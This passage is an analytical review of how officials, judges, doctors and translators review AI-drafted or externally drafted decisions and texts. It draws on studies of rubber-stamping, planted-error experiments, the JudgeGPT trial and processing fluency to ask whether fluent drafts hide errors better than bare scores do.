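The comparison works only if the judge decides first. *How Should a Judge Be* (2016) describes Gulati and Posner's interviews with 75 federal appellate judges. In the arrangement they call standard, the judge gives the clerk guidance, including the outcome, and then edits the clerk's draft. According to Wu, in areas of law he knows well, Rodriguez sometimes decides the case and then has an AI tool draft the ruling. In Nevada, the tool proposes the outcome, though the referee has attended the hearing and may well have formed a view before reading the draft. But a caseworker who sees only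 the paper file could easily open the draft before thinking about the case.

Oldfather points out that if writing improves reasoning, the judge loses that benefit even when a human clerk writes the draft, because the clerk's reasoning improves instead. He leaves open whether careful editing could provide the same benefit, but suspects that it could not.

With a language model, the older test may disappear. A clerk who can't write a sound opinion supporting the judge's decision can go back to the judge and explain why. A language model can usually produce a respectable argument for either side, so a well-written draft is poor evidence that its outcome is right. Schauer's kind of discipline survives a little better, because people can still hold an agency to the reasons in a ruling that its referee signed, whoever wrote them. But a referee who did not choose the reason may not notice how many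 other cases it covers.

### When is it worth checking?

A simple model can show where the two sides disagree. It is an invented illustration, and none of its numbers come from a real agency. Suppose that a reviewer can either accept an output or check it, and counts every cost in minutes of their own time. That includes the felt cost of a mistake, such as embarrassment, a complaint or a bad conscience. The model has five quantities:

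- *p* is the chance, as the reviewer sees it, that the output is wrong.
- *d* is the chance that checking reveals an error if there is one.
- *L* is the felt cost of letting an error through.
- *r* is the cost of fixing an error.
- *c* is the cost of checking.

Accepting the output costs *p* × *L* on average. Checking always costs *c*. If there is an error, the reviewer also pays *r* for finding it or *L* for missing it, so the average cost of checking is *c* + *p* × *d* × *r* + *p* × (1 − *d*) × *L*. Checking is the cheaper choice when

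*p* × *d* × (*L* − *r*) > *c*

The left side is what the reviewer can expect to gain by checking. Here are three cases, all with *L* at 60 minutes.

| Output | *p* | *d* | *r* | Expected gain | *c* | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0.10 | 0.8 | 5 | 4.4 | 4 | Check |
| Plain draft | 0.05 | 0.5 | 45 | 0.375 | 15 | Sign |
| Draft with linked evidence | 0.10 | 0.9 | 20 | 3.6 | 3 | Check |

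Checking and fixing a score takes little extra work because the official has to write the decision anyway. The plain draft follows the pessimists' account. It reads well enough to make the reviewer half as suspicious, its errors are harder to find, and writing a new ruling takes 45 minutes. The linked draft follows the optimists' account, in which the reviewer stays alert, finds most errors quickly and can often repair part of the text.

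Each argument is about a particular term, and different evidence would settle each one.

| Term | Why drafts may be harder | Why drafts may be easier | Evidence that would help |
|---|---|---|---|
| *p* | Polished text seems less likely to be wrong | Weak reasons are there to see | Reviewers' estimates of error in equally accurate drafts, some polished and some rough |
| *d* | The reviewer has no first view, and the framing is hidden | The reviewer can test each fact and step | Catch rates when researchers plant known errors in drafts and scores |
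| *r* | A new outcome means a new ruling | The reviewer can correct one part | Outcome changes with and without software that redrafts the ruling |
| *c* | The reviewer must compare a long text with the record | Links lead straight to the source | Timed reviews with and without links |

The optimists could fairly object to the value of *d* for scores. Someone checking a bare number has to rebuild the case and may never find out why the tool disagreed. If *d* were 0.4, the expected gain from checking a score would fall to 2.2 minutes, and the reviewer would accept the score without checking it. So even if the model is accurate for plain drafts, scores may not be any better.

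Links alone would not make drafts worth checking. If the linked draft still took 45 minutes to rewrite, checking it would take 3 minutes for an expected gain of 1.35 minutes, so the reviewer would sign without checking. Checking is worthwhile only if fixing an error takes less than about 27 minutes. An agency that buys good links but makes referees write every reversal from scratch may therefore see little benefit.

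A better tool can also discourage checking. The 0.10 in the linked case happens to match the error rate that Nevada's contract allows. If a referee believed the tool was wrong only 8 percent of the time, checking would gain 2.88 minutes, slightly less than the time it takes, and the referee would stop checking. Eight in every hundred claimants would still get a wrong decision, and their loss would enter the referee's calculation only to the extent that it affected the referee.

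Real reviewers do not make these calculations. The Los Angeles caseworkers' beliefs about their chatbot's accuracy were almost unrelated to its actual accuracy, so *p* may depend more on the reviewer than on the tool. The model also leaves out mistaken overrides and uses the same *d* for all errors, although a false citation is surely easier to find than a missing fact.

*L* depends largely on what happens to a referee who signs a bad ruling, and neither side's argument is about it. For the plain draft, *L* would have to rise from one hour to almost eleven before checking was worth the referee's time, if nothing else changed. The office can also affect *r*. DETR investigates when a referee disagrees with the tool. If dealing with an investigation brought the total time for a correction above 60 minutes, a referee in this model would never check a draft, however likely it was to be wrong.

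## The case that the workplace matters more than the format

Some people think poor review depends mainly on working conditions, rather than on whether officials are given a score or a drafted ruling. On this view, officials check carefully when they have time, know what to look for and expect trouble if they miss a mistake. If none of these conditions is met, they will accept either one with equally little thought.

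If this view is right, the quality of review should change when an office changes only its working conditions, but not when it changes only the kind of output being reviewed. Working conditions are easier to study, partly because officials were signing decisions written by other people long before AI could write them.

### Signing a prosecutor's draft

Harris County, Texas, which includes Houston, accounts for more executions since 1977 than any US state except Texas. A prisoner on death row there can bring a capital habeas proceeding, which asks the courts to consider facts that never came up at trial, for example because the defence lawyer failed to look for them. The prosecutors and the defence each file "proposed findings", a complete draft of the decision in numbered paragraphs. The trial judge should consider both drafts before issuing findings that settle the disputed facts. The Texas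 Court of Criminal Appeals makes the final decision, but it usually accepts the judge's findings, and federal courts later defer to them too.

*The Problem of "Rubber-Stamping" in State Capital Habeas Proceedings* (Steiker, Marcus and Posel, 2018) compared prosecutors' drafts with judges' findings in 191 contested proceedings since 1995. In all of them, the prosecutors wanted the judge to recommend against relief, so that the conviction and sentence would stand.

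| What the judge did | Proceedings |
|---|---|
| Signed the prosecutors' draft under its original heading | 167 |
| Adopted every finding but made cosmetic changes, such as a new title | 16 |
| Recommended against relief in original findings | 2 |
| Recommended relief | 6 |

Judges adopted the whole draft 96 percent of the time and reached a different outcome about 3 percent of the time. The Polish caseworkers overrode their profiling tool at a similar rate. Of the 40 judges whose full records the researchers could trace, 34 had never changed a finding.

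Prosecutors may have been right in most of these cases, and a judge who agrees with a draft has little reason to reword it. The speed of signing is suspicious but hard to interpret. One judge signed 169 findings on the day prosecutors filed them, but after a four-day hearing. Handwritten notes in the court files suggest that prosecutors sometimes gave judges copies informally, so judges may have had some drafts before they were filed.

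The mistakes that judges left in are better evidence. In Anthony Medina's case, the judge adopted 254 findings that misspelled the name of one of Medina's trial lawyers throughout. They also relied on a statement from his other lawyer, who said he had chosen not to use Medina's record of good behaviour in jail because juries are rarely impressed by it. The transcript showed this lawyer trying to make exactly that argument and having to stop because he had no evidence for it. (Marcus was representing Medina in federal court when the article came out.)

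In another case, a judge signed the prosecutors' findings one day after they filed them and ten days before the defence filed its own. She wasn't the judge on the case, and she later withdrew the findings as "signed in error".

A psychologist's evidence helped defeat Steven Butler's claim that he was intellectually disabled, which would have spared him execution if it had succeeded. The psychologist later agreed, in a disciplinary settlement, to stop evaluating death-row prisoners. The appeals court sent the case back for the judge to reconsider. Prosecutors deleted the word "credible" from at least 19 findings that cited the psychologist, and the judge signed the new version unchanged.

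At least one prisoner, Martin Draughon, later won in federal court. His expert said the fatal bullet had ricocheted, which supported his claim that he had fired over people's heads. The state judge held no hearing and signed findings that rejected this evidence. A federal court did hold a hearing, and the facts that came out contradicted the findings.

Steiker and colleagues blame the judges' working conditions. Harris County's trial judges have no law clerks to help them write long decisions, and the county sent more than 50 people to death row between 1999 and 2003. Judges stand in partisan elections, where an opponent can use a ruling for a death-row prisoner against them. At least 37 of the 47 judges who signed findings had once worked for the district attorney. Many were also reviewing trials they had run themselves.

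But the researchers think the practice lasted mainly because higher courts accepted it. Judges risked very little by agreeing with the prosecutors and could expect much closer attention if they disagreed. In 2012 Judge Shawna Reagan held a five-day hearing and, on her last day in office, recommended relief for a prisoner named Eric Cathey. The appeals court rejected her findings and pointed out the date. It had accepted, without any such comment, findings against prisoners that other judges signed in their last days in office.

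These explanations are plausible, but the study does not test them, because it has no comparison group of judges who have law clerks or don't face elections. The practice also occurs outside Harris County. According to the Death Penalty Information Center, Alabama courts adopted an 89-page order from the state attorney general's office one business day after receiving it, and left the word "proposed" in the title.

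The effort of writing a new decision can't explain much of why Harris County judges so rarely signed the defence's draft in contested cases. Texas law required the defence to file a draft as well, so a judge who disagreed with the prosecutors could often have signed that one, but the researchers confirmed only three contested cases in which a judge did. A referee who rejects an AI draft, by contrast, has to write a new ruling. This difference counts against using Harris County as evidence that drafts are harder to review than scores, even though the judges received finished text.

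#### How far the comparison goes

A prosecutor's draft is known to be partisan, so the judge has a reason to be suspicious and the defence has a reason to point out mistakes. An AI tool has no client, so a referee in an unemployment appeal may be less suspicious of its drafts, and nobody may have the job of arguing against them. On the other hand, a referee can reject an AI draft without offending a former colleague or giving an election opponent a campaign issue. Some Harris County judges may also have signed prosecutors' drafts because they wanted the prosecutors to win, and referees have no obvious equivalent motive.

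A law clerk's draft is a closer match because the clerk works for the judge. But if the draft leaves out a witness, the judge can ask why, and the clerk, who has read the file, can explain or admit the oversight. A language model will also answer, but the judge has to check that answer too, because it is also generated text.

The Harris County evidence shows that legal training and a life-or-death decision are not enough to make people edit a text someone else wrote. We can't use it to estimate how often referees will sign bad AI drafts.

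### A second reader for veterans' appeals

The US Board of Veterans' Appeals handles work much more like Nevada's. It mostly decides disputes over disability benefits. About 90 judges historically decided some 50,000 cases a year, or about 550 each, which is more than two every working day. Mass decision-making of this kind is common. Ames, Handan-Nader and colleagues report in *Due Process and Mass Adjudication* that federal agencies now decide more cases than all the main federal courts combined.

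For nearly 15 years, the board picked 5 to 10 percent of its draft decisions at random and sent them to a team of full-time staff attorneys for an extra check. If an attorney found a legal error, they wrote a memo to the judge, who could correct the draft before the board issued it. Ho, Handan-Nader and colleagues (2019), in *Quality Review of Mass Adjudication*, used records of nearly 600,000 cases to test whether the check worked. The random selection makes this a strong test, because the drafts that got the check should have been no better or worse than the rest.

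The extra check made no measurable difference to how often veterans appealed decisions or how often decisions came back to the board for reconsideration.

Ho told Stanford News, in *Stanford Research Finds Flaws in Veterans’ Claims System* (2019), that the program had conflicting purposes. The team was supposed to find errors, but its findings also produced the accuracy rate the board reported to Congress, and the board's funding depended partly on its performance figures. The reported rate stayed between 91 and 95 percent for over a decade, partly because the standard for counting errors was very lenient. When veterans appealed decisions in which the team had found no error, nearly three quarters of the cases came back. Veterans with strong cases are more likely to appeal, so this doesn't mean three quarters of all the approved decisions were flawed. But it does suggest that the team was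 overlooking, or choosing not to count, the kinds of error that matter on appeal.

This complicates the idea that reviewers mainly need more time. The staff attorneys were specialists who checked decisions full-time, and Ho described their reviews as intensive. If he is right about the cause, they failed because of what the office wanted from them. But their failure also fits the theory that errors in finished text are hard to find, and the study can't separate the two explanations because the team reviewed only finished decisions.

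Pressure to produce more decisions was also growing. The Social Security Administration had asked its disability judges for almost 20 percent more over a few years. The veterans' board decided 52,661 cases in 2017 and 85,288 in 2018, a rise of 62 percent, according to *When the VA misrepresents performance, veterans suffer*, a commentary from SIEPR, a Stanford economic policy institute. In 2017 about 100 of the board's attorneys complained to Congress about its higher production quota, among other things. Yet the board reported 94 percent accuracy for 2018, much as before. Quality may have held steady, but since the accuracy rate barely changed while output rose by more than half, it probably doesn't measure much.

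The board still checks a random sample of drafts every month. The GAO, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the board had not fully assessed why its most common errors occur. An agency that doesn't know whether its errors come from haste, poor training or confusing files will have trouble choosing a remedy.

### The JudgeGPT trial

If working conditions matter, training should change what people do with the same tool. Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026), in *Courts of Tomorrow*, tested this with 1,559 trial judges in Pakistan, about half the country's total. They built JudgeGPT, a chatbot based on OpenAI's GPT-4 models. When a judge asks a question, the software searches about 129,000 Pakistani rulings and statutes, gives the model the ten most relevant passages, and links to them in the answer's footnotes.

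The researchers randomly assigned the judges to three groups. The first group received JudgeGPT and targeted training in six 90-minute evening classes over three weeks. These judges practised research, summarising and drafting with the tool, and learned to check its sources and watch for invented citations. The second group received JudgeGPT and a general course on technology and law that did not teach them to use the tool. The control group took the general course without receiving JudgeGPT.

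| Group | Judges | Logins per judge by week 40 | Prompts per judge by week 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| JudgeGPT and targeted training | 1,197 | nearly 60 | more than 200 |
| JudgeGPT and general course | 180 | about 20 | fewer than 50 |
| General course only | 182 | no access | no access |

Over 40 weeks, targeted training increased judges' use of JudgeGPT about fourfold, measured by prompts. The gap is larger in the totals for the whole trial, but that comparison is less fair because many of the judges with targeted training had access for longer. Both groups with JudgeGPT became more supportive of using AI in their work, by about the same amount, but most judges needed training to use it regularly.

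Targeted training also led judges to use JudgeGPT more for improving and summarising text, and less for open legal questions, where invented answers are a greater risk and checking takes longer. In nearly 60 percent of all prompts, judges asked for an explanation of law or procedure. In about a fifth, the judge had apparently decided the result and wanted help wording it. In another fifth, the judge asked the tool to work out the right decision, supply the reasoning, or write an order with little guidance.

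#### More cases resolved

Districts with a larger share of trained judges also resolved more cases. The court records cover whole districts rather than individual judges, so Mehmood and colleagues compared districts by the share of their judges who had received JudgeGPT and targeted training in March 2024. They estimate that the median district, where this share was about 20 percent, resolved 1,848 more cases in a year than it would have with no trained judges, an increase equal to 6.3 percent of the average of about 29,200.

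This is a surprisingly large effect. If all the extra cases came from the trained fifth of the judges, each of them would have had to resolve nearly a third more than before. Yet judges with targeted training logged in only about one and a half times a week on average, and they did not report working longer hours. JudgeGPT may have removed a bottleneck for judges who have little help with research or writing. The records cover only about the first nine months, though, so it would be good to see whether the effect lasts.

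The 6.3 percent estimate also covers the tool and the targeted training together. It is not possible to tell how much of the gain came from training, because the judges who took the general course did not start until February 2025, after these records end.

The researchers estimated savings of about $38.50 for every dollar spent on JudgeGPT. They based this on the salaries of the extra judges the courts would otherwise have needed, so the estimate leaves out the cost of wrong decisions.

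#### Appeals and writing quality

There was no sign that faster work led to more appeals. Appeals averaged about 19 per 1,000 resolved cases, and the rate fell by less than 1 percent in districts with more trained judges, though the evidence for that fall is weak.

This is some reassurance that judges did not start issuing obviously bad decisions, but it says little about how many errors they caught. A person who loses a case may not notice the error, or may not have the money to appeal. Others appeal decisions that are perfectly correct. The appeals in these figures go to other judges in the same trial-court system, and higher courts may take years to review the cases. Better writing could even reduce appeals by making wrong decisions more convincing. An invented example shows how errors and appeals could move in opposite directions:

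| | Before the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong decisions per 1,000 | 50 | 70 |
| Share of wrong decisions appealed | 10% | 8% |
| Share of right decisions appealed | 1.5% | 1.4% |
| Appeals per 1,000 decisions | 19.3 | 18.6 |

Errors could rise by 40 percent while appeals fall. Nothing in the trial suggests that this happened, but the appeal rate alone could not rule it out. The veterans' board study had a somewhat better measure because it also counted cases that came back for reconsideration.

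Mehmood and colleagues also examined the judges' writing. They used a GPT model to compare opinions that the same judge had written before and after the trial began, without labels showing which came first. The model rated the later opinion higher about 59 percent of the time for judges with JudgeGPT and targeted training, and 42 percent for the control group. The difference is too uncertain to rule out no effect. Two Pakistani lawyers agreed with the model's ratings 71 percent of the time, about as often as they agreed with each other, so its ratings were reasonable. The length and readability of the opinions barely changed.

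But the model compared opinions with each other, not with the evidence in each case, so an opinion that misdescribed a witness could still win if it was clear and well organised.

The trial supports the workplace view in one respect, because judges with the same tool used it differently after different training. It does not show that training made them better at finding mistakes, because the researchers did not measure how many of JudgeGPT's errors the judges caught. Judges also chose when to ask for help, whereas Nevada's referees receive a complete ruling to approve. The trial most resembles Nevada's arrangement where judges asked for a decision or a whole order, and it would be useful to know how carefully they read those replies.

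### Two federal rulings that nobody checked

In the summer of 2025, federal judges Henry Wingate of Mississippi and Julien Neals of New Jersey each withdrew a ruling after lawyers pointed out serious errors. MeriTalk, a news site about government technology, reported that Wingate's order misquoted the law and cited statements from four people who had nothing to do with the case. Neals's opinion attributed invented quotations to the defendants. That October, the Senate Judiciary Committee published the judges' explanations in *Grassley Releases Judges’ Responses Owning Up to AI Use*.

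Wingate (2025) wrote that a law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search tool, to help draft the order. Drafts in his office normally go through several levels of review, including a citation check, but the court published an early draft that had not been through this review. He called this "a lapse in human oversight". He now requires a second clerk to review every draft independently before it reaches him, and his staff must print each cited case and attach it to the final draft.

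Neals (2025) gave a very similar account. A law school intern had used ChatGPT for legal research without telling anyone, despite Neals's ban on generative AI. Again, an early draft went out without the usual review. Neals had explained the ban only in conversation, and has since put it in writing.

Both judges explained the failure and the remedy in terms of office procedure, which fits the workplace view well. But they had a reason to prefer this explanation, since a skipped check is less embarrassing than a check that missed invented quotations. Neither judge said whether he had read the draft before it went out.

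The R Street Institute, a think tank that favours light regulation of AI, cites these rulings as examples of automation bias. That is not quite right if the judges' accounts are accurate, because the people who were supposed to check the drafts never got the chance. The clerk or the intern may have trusted the AI too much, but we can't use the two cases to estimate how many errors the checkers would have caught.

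The institute's point about accountability is more useful. It notes that lawyers who file AI-generated errors can face sanctions, while judges face few formal consequences. Wingate and Neals did have to answer to a senator and received much bad publicity, but that was because the parties had lawyers who read the rulings closely. A claimant without a lawyer might not have noticed the errors.

Format may also have played a part. A person's early draft often looks unfinished, with gaps, notes and missing citations. An AI draft can look finished within minutes, which would make it easier to publish by mistake. An office that relies on people noticing that a draft isn't ready may need a more formal rule once it starts using AI.

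### Testing the view

If the workplace explained everything, changing the format within one office would make no difference. None of the evidence from Texas, Pakistan or the veterans' board can test this. The Texas judges and the board's attorneys reviewed finished text, and in Pakistan, Mehmood and colleagues varied training and access rather than the kind of output.

The election effect that Angelova and colleagues found in bail decisions shows that working conditions can change behaviour when the format stays the same. Albright's Kentucky bail result shows that a change of format can matter within the same courts, so the claim that only the workplace matters is too strong, even for risk scores.

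But the Kentucky result also shows how hard it is to separate the effect of the format from the effect of the workplace. If the recommendation worked by shielding judges from blame, as Albright suspects, the new format changed a working condition, the judges' risk of being blamed. Drafted decisions could also change working conditions, because a manager who sees that they save time may give each referee more cases.

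A direct test would take one office and randomly give its reviewers either a score or a draft for each case, with some errors planted in both. It would also need to vary the time they have. Suppose it used 10 minutes and 30 minutes, the two ends of Nevada's estimate for a review. These invented catch rates show what different theories might predict:

| Theory | Score, 30 min | Score, 10 min | Draft, 30 min | Draft, 10 min |
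|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the workplace matters | 60% | 30% | 60% | 30% |
| Only the format matters | 60% | 60% | 40% | 40% |
| Time pressure does more harm to drafts | 60% | 45% | 60% | 20% |

The last row seems the most plausible, because an official short of time can sign a draft without opening the file but can hardly write a decision from a score alone.

If that is right, an agency could test its drafting tool with volunteers who have plenty of time, find that they review drafts as well as they review scores, and conclude that the format is harmless. The difference between the two would appear only after the tool went into daily use and the caseload grew. Agencies often buy these tools to clear a backlog, and many of their reviewers will probably be working under that kind of caseload.

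## Does fluent text hide errors?

Bryan Driscoll argues that errors are hard to catch in writing that sounds authoritative, which is probably the most common objection to AI-drafted decisions. If he is right, even referees with plenty of time and good training would miss mistakes they would have caught in a rougher text.

The objection combines three claims: people judge a statement more likely to be true when it is easy to read, they trust an answer more when it is long or sounds confident, and reviewers therefore miss more errors. The first two are about how a text makes people feel, and a reviewer who feels confident may still check. The third is the only one about review itself, and there is much less evidence for it.

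### Why easy reading can feel like truth

Psychologists call the ease with which someone takes in information "processing fluency". The theory is that people notice this ease without knowing its source, and treat it as a sign that the information is familiar or true. This shortcut often works, because statements people have seen many times are easy to read and usually true.

In a 1999 experiment, Rolf Reber and Norbert Schwarz showed people statements such as "Osorno is in Chile" in colours that were easy or hard to read against the background. People judged the easy-to-read statements true slightly more often. Wording can have a similar effect. In 2000, Matthew McGlone and Jessica Tofighbakhsh found that people thought unfamiliar rhyming sayings, such as "woes unite foes", were more accurate than non-rhyming versions with the same meaning. But the effect disappeared when the researchers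 told people to separate a saying's style from its claim. This is encouraging because a large part of a reviewer's job is to separate the two.

Knowing the subject may help less than one would hope. Lisa Fazio and colleagues reported in 2015 that people rated false statements as truer if they had seen them earlier in the session, even when they knew the correct answer. Repetition makes a statement easier to process, so a referee who knows the law well might still find a familiar-sounding misstatement of it plausible. However, the participants rated single sentences and were not asked to check them for mistakes against a source.

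Hard-to-read type does not make people reason better, although it should if easy reading makes them careless. Adam Alter and colleagues seemed to show such an effect in 2007, when they gave 40 students three maths problems that each have a tempting wrong answer. Of the students who read the problems in normal type, 90 percent got at least one wrong, compared with 35 percent of those who read them in small grey type. The result became famous, but in 2015 Andrew Meyer, Shane Frederick and colleagues pooled the experiment with 16 attempts to repeat it and found that hard-to-read type slowed people down slightly and had no effect on how many problems they solved.

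The failed replications weaken the claim that a feeling of ease leads to careless thinking, which is the claim that matters for review. They also suggest that an agency can't make its referees more careful by making drafts unpleasant to read. They don't affect the finding that easy statements seem truer.

### Long answers and confident answers

Language models usually explain their answers, sometimes at length. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, tested how these explanations affect trust. They showed each of 301 people a model's answers to 40 questions and asked how likely each answer was to be right. The participants mostly lacked the knowledge to judge the answers themselves, so they had to rely on the text.

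In some experiments, the researchers varied the length of the explanation. One model's long explanations had a median of 115 words and its short ones 34, and the shortest version was a single line such as "I am sure that the answer is [A]". People had more confidence in longer explanations, but the extra words did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. The researchers measured this by how often a participant rated a randomly chosen right answer higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing would score 50 percent. Participants scored 54 percent with long explanations and 57 percent with the single line, too small a difference to mean much.

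Tone also had a strong effect, with people trusting "I am not sure" much less than "I am sure". This is sensible if the tone matches the model's accuracy. The tone of the ordinary explanations matched accuracy badly. The models' internal probabilities for their answers separated right answers from wrong ones about 75 to 78 percent of the time, while people who read the ordinary explanations did so about 60 percent of the time.

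Steyvers and colleagues then simulated a system that words its explanations according to the model's internal confidence. People became better at recognising doubtful answers, but their own answers did not improve, because recognising a doubtful answer did not tell them the right one. When participants in the multiple-choice experiments overrode the model, they were right 33 percent of the time, but would have been right 39 percent of the time had they kept its answers. A referee who doubts a statement in a draft is in a better position because they can go back to the evidence.

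Extra text does not always raise confidence. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) compared AI advice that came with an explanation of its verdict, an explanation of its uncertainty, or no explanation. People's average confidence in their own decisions was between 5.7 and 5.8 on a seven-point scale in all three groups. This may not contradict Steyvers and colleagues, who asked about confidence in the model's answer. But it is a reason not to assume that people who trust a text more will also feel surer of their own decisions.

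### Doctors and drafts with planted errors

The closest test of reviewing a whole draft comes from medicine, where many health systems use language models to draft replies to patients' messages, which a doctor can edit and send. In 2025 Biro and colleagues published a simulation of this task in *npj Digital Medicine*. According to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*, they asked 20 primary care doctors to handle 18 AI drafts, four of which contained serious errors. One draft misspelled the name of a medicine, and another gave outdated advice about COVID-19 vaccines. A third missed the urgent signs of a possible blood clot. The last treated a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, as a stomach bug.

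In PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, 20 doctors missed the errors in an average of 66.6 percent of the four faulty drafts. At least 13 doctors missed each error, and between 35 and 45 percent sent each faulty draft unedited. Only one doctor corrected all four.

At least 13 doctors missed an error and at most nine sent that draft unedited, so at least four must have edited the draft and still left the error in.

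The simulation shows that qualified people miss dangerous errors in AI drafts, but it is less clear that smooth writing was the reason. A misspelled medicine name makes a text slightly less smooth, and at least 65 percent of the doctors missed that error too. It seems more likely that they read quickly than that good prose persuaded them. Fourteen of the 18 drafts had no planted error, and 90 percent of the doctors said afterwards that they trusted the drafts, so they may have seen little reason to read slowly.

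The diabetes error fits the fluency argument better, because a reply about a stomach bug reads well until the reader thinks about the symptoms. Only five doctors flagged it. But *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) reports that doctors caught omissions about as often as objective errors, so errors that weren't visible in the text don't seem to have been much harder to find.

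We also can't tell how many of the errors the drafts caused, because the simulation had no comparison group of doctors who wrote their own replies. Some of those doctors might have missed the blood clot or the diabetes too. In the experiment by Gosciak and colleagues, the Los Angeles caseworkers got most of their questions wrong even without a chatbot. The patients in the simulation were also fictitious. In everyday work, staff can ignore the drafts, and at a large New York health system they used only 19.4 percent of them, according to *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025).

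A small radiology experiment had a more reassuring result. In *The Impact of AI Assistance on Radiology Reporting* (Acosta, Dogra and colleagues, 2024), three readers reported on 20 chest scans, starting from either a simulated AI draft or a standard template. Half of the drafts contained one to three planted errors. The final reports averaged 0.27 clinically significant errors with a draft and 0.38 with the template, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The median reporting time fell from 573 seconds with the template to 435 with a draft.

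With three readers, the experiment could have missed a fairly large effect. Four of the researchers also worked part-time for a company that makes radiology AI. The template was itself a finished text describing a patient with nothing wrong, so readers had to correct it whenever a scan showed a problem. Still, the readers had to look at the scan to write any report, whereas a doctor in the patient-reply simulation could skim the message and approve a plausible reply. Whether a referee's work is more like reading scans or answering messages depends on how often the referee goes back to the file.

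People can also correct machine text well when its errors stand out. *For the record*, a review of research on AI note-taking in health care, reports that human checks cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6 percent to 7.8 percent. Speech recognition often produces words that make no sense in context. A doctor who dictated the note also knows what it should contain, as a referee who held the hearing would know some of what belongs in a ruling.

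### Forty years of practice in one profession

Translators have the longest record of correcting machine-written text, a job they call post-editing. That record is useful here because machine translation became more fluent partway through it. Older systems pieced translations together from statistics about words and phrases, and the result was often clumsy. Around 2016, companies such as Google switched to neural networks, whose output reads much more like a person's.

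The improvement was uneven. *Fine-grained human evaluation of neural versus phrase-based machine translation* (2017) counted the words that annotators marked as wrong in translations by an older, phrase-based system and a neural one.

| Type of error | Older system | Neural system |
|---|---|---|
| Fluency, such as bad grammar or word order | 641 | 188 |
| Accuracy, meaning the translation does not match the original | 369 | 266 |

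Fluency errors fell by 71 percent, but accuracy errors fell by only 28 percent. Most of the errors in the older output were visible to anyone who could read the language. In the neural output, more than half were errors of meaning, which an editor can be sure of finding only by comparing the output with the original.

*The impact of Google Neural Machine Translation on Post-editing by student translators* (Yamada, 2019) compares how two groups of students dealt with major errors in Google's translation of a 486-word passage about Steve Jobs. Masaru Yamada had 43 Japanese students correct the translation in 2014, then repeated the exercise with 28 similar students after Google changed its system.

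| | Older system | Neural system |
|---|---|---|
| Major errors in the machine's text | 31 | 10 |
| Average number corrected | 24.1 | 6.8 |
| Catch rate | 77.7% | 68% |
| Average number left | 6.9 | 3.2 |

The students caught a smaller share of the errors in the smoother, neural text, but their final translations from it had fewer than half as many errors as those from the other text. They also made fewer changes to the neural text, but didn't find the work significantly easier. Yamada thinks neural errors are harder to correct because they resemble human ones. *Neural Machine Translation Quality and Post-Editing Performance* (2021) also cites research suggesting that very fluent output makes editing more demanding and more prone to error.

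The fall in the catch rate is weak evidence on its own. With only ten major errors in the neural text, a catch rate of 77.7 percent would have meant correcting about one more error per student. There is also another explanation. A better system may remove the easy errors and leave the hard ones, so that the catch rate falls even though no particular error has become harder to see. In this invented example, editors always catch 90 percent of easy errors and 50 percent of hard ones:

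| | Older system | Newer system |
|---|---|---|
| Easy errors | 20 | 5 |
| Hard errors | 10 | 5 |
| Errors caught | 23 | 7 |
| Catch rate | 77% | 70% |
| Errors left | 7 | 3 |

The result is close to Yamada's, and fluency plays no part in it. To tell whether fluent text hides errors or the remaining errors are simply hard to find, researchers would have to plant the same errors in a rough and a smooth version of one text. The answer matters to an agency because, if the errors are simply hard to find, making the text rougher would not help.

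Professional translators do better than students, but they too leave errors of meaning. Yamada cites a 2017 study by Comparin and Mendes in which human editors corrected 85 percent of the errors in English-to-Italian machine translations. They handled fluency errors well but left relatively many accuracy errors. In *Machine Translation and Post-Editing* (2026), language-technology experts produced more polished texts than translators, with fewer errors of language and terminology, but conveyed the content less precisely. A manager who judged the two groups by how well their texts read would therefore have preferred the less precise one.

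Careful professionals can nevertheless find serious errors in neural machine translations. In *QE4PE*, Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues (2025) planted 13 critical errors in such translations, for instance by negating a statement or changing a number. Three professional translators for each of two languages edited the texts, and the researchers highlighted every passage that at least two of the three had changed. These highlights covered most of the planted errors. Translators work sentence by sentence with the original beside them, which is a much stricter routine than reading a draft from top to bottom. Earlier research cited in the 2021 study found that editors who could not see the original produced worse translations. A referee who reviews a ruling without opening the file is also working without the source material.

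### Text compared with a bare answer

Most of this evidence shows that people miss errors in drafts, but not whether they miss more errors in drafts than in scores. Testing that requires showing some people the machine's answer without the prose. Two experiments come fairly close to this design.

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 people eight yes-or-no questions each, such as whether more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. A fictional AI called Theta answered every question and was wrong half the time. For each question, people saw either its answer alone or the answer with a paragraph of explanation, three links to sources, or both.

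| What people saw | Wrong answers they rejected (catch rate) | Right answers they rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 21.8% | 32.8% |
| Answer and explanation | 17.2% | 21.8% |
| Answer and sources | 31.8% | 26.6% |
| Answer, explanation and sources | 23.1% | 20.1% |

Adding an explanation lowered the catch rate by almost five percentage points, but it also stopped people from rejecting many right answers, which matters more when the tool is accurate. Suppose people behaved the same way with 1,000 answers from a tool that is right 90 percent of the time. About 373 answers would be wrong after review if people saw only the answer, and about 279 if they also saw the explanation. Accepting every answer would leave 100 wrong. Kim and colleagues deliberately chose questions that most people get wrong, so few offices would review this badly. But the example shows that explanations can improve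 final decisions even when they hide errors.

The content of the text made a larger difference. Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One said that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million and 430 million, which is roughly half. People rejected 30.3 percent of the wrong answers when the explanation contained a contradiction, and 16.7 percent when it did not. This supports the optimists' argument that written reasons give a reader something to test, although about 70 percent of people still accepted the wrong answer when the explanation contradicted itself. The researchers did not assign the contradictions at random, so those three questions may have been easier for other reasons.

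When Theta was wrong, people who clicked on a source link got the answer right 37.0 percent of the time, compared with 24.2 percent for those who had links and did not click. More careful people may have clicked more often, which would explain part of the gap. Of the 308 participants, 189 never clicked, so an agency that adds links to its drafts should not assume that referees will open them.

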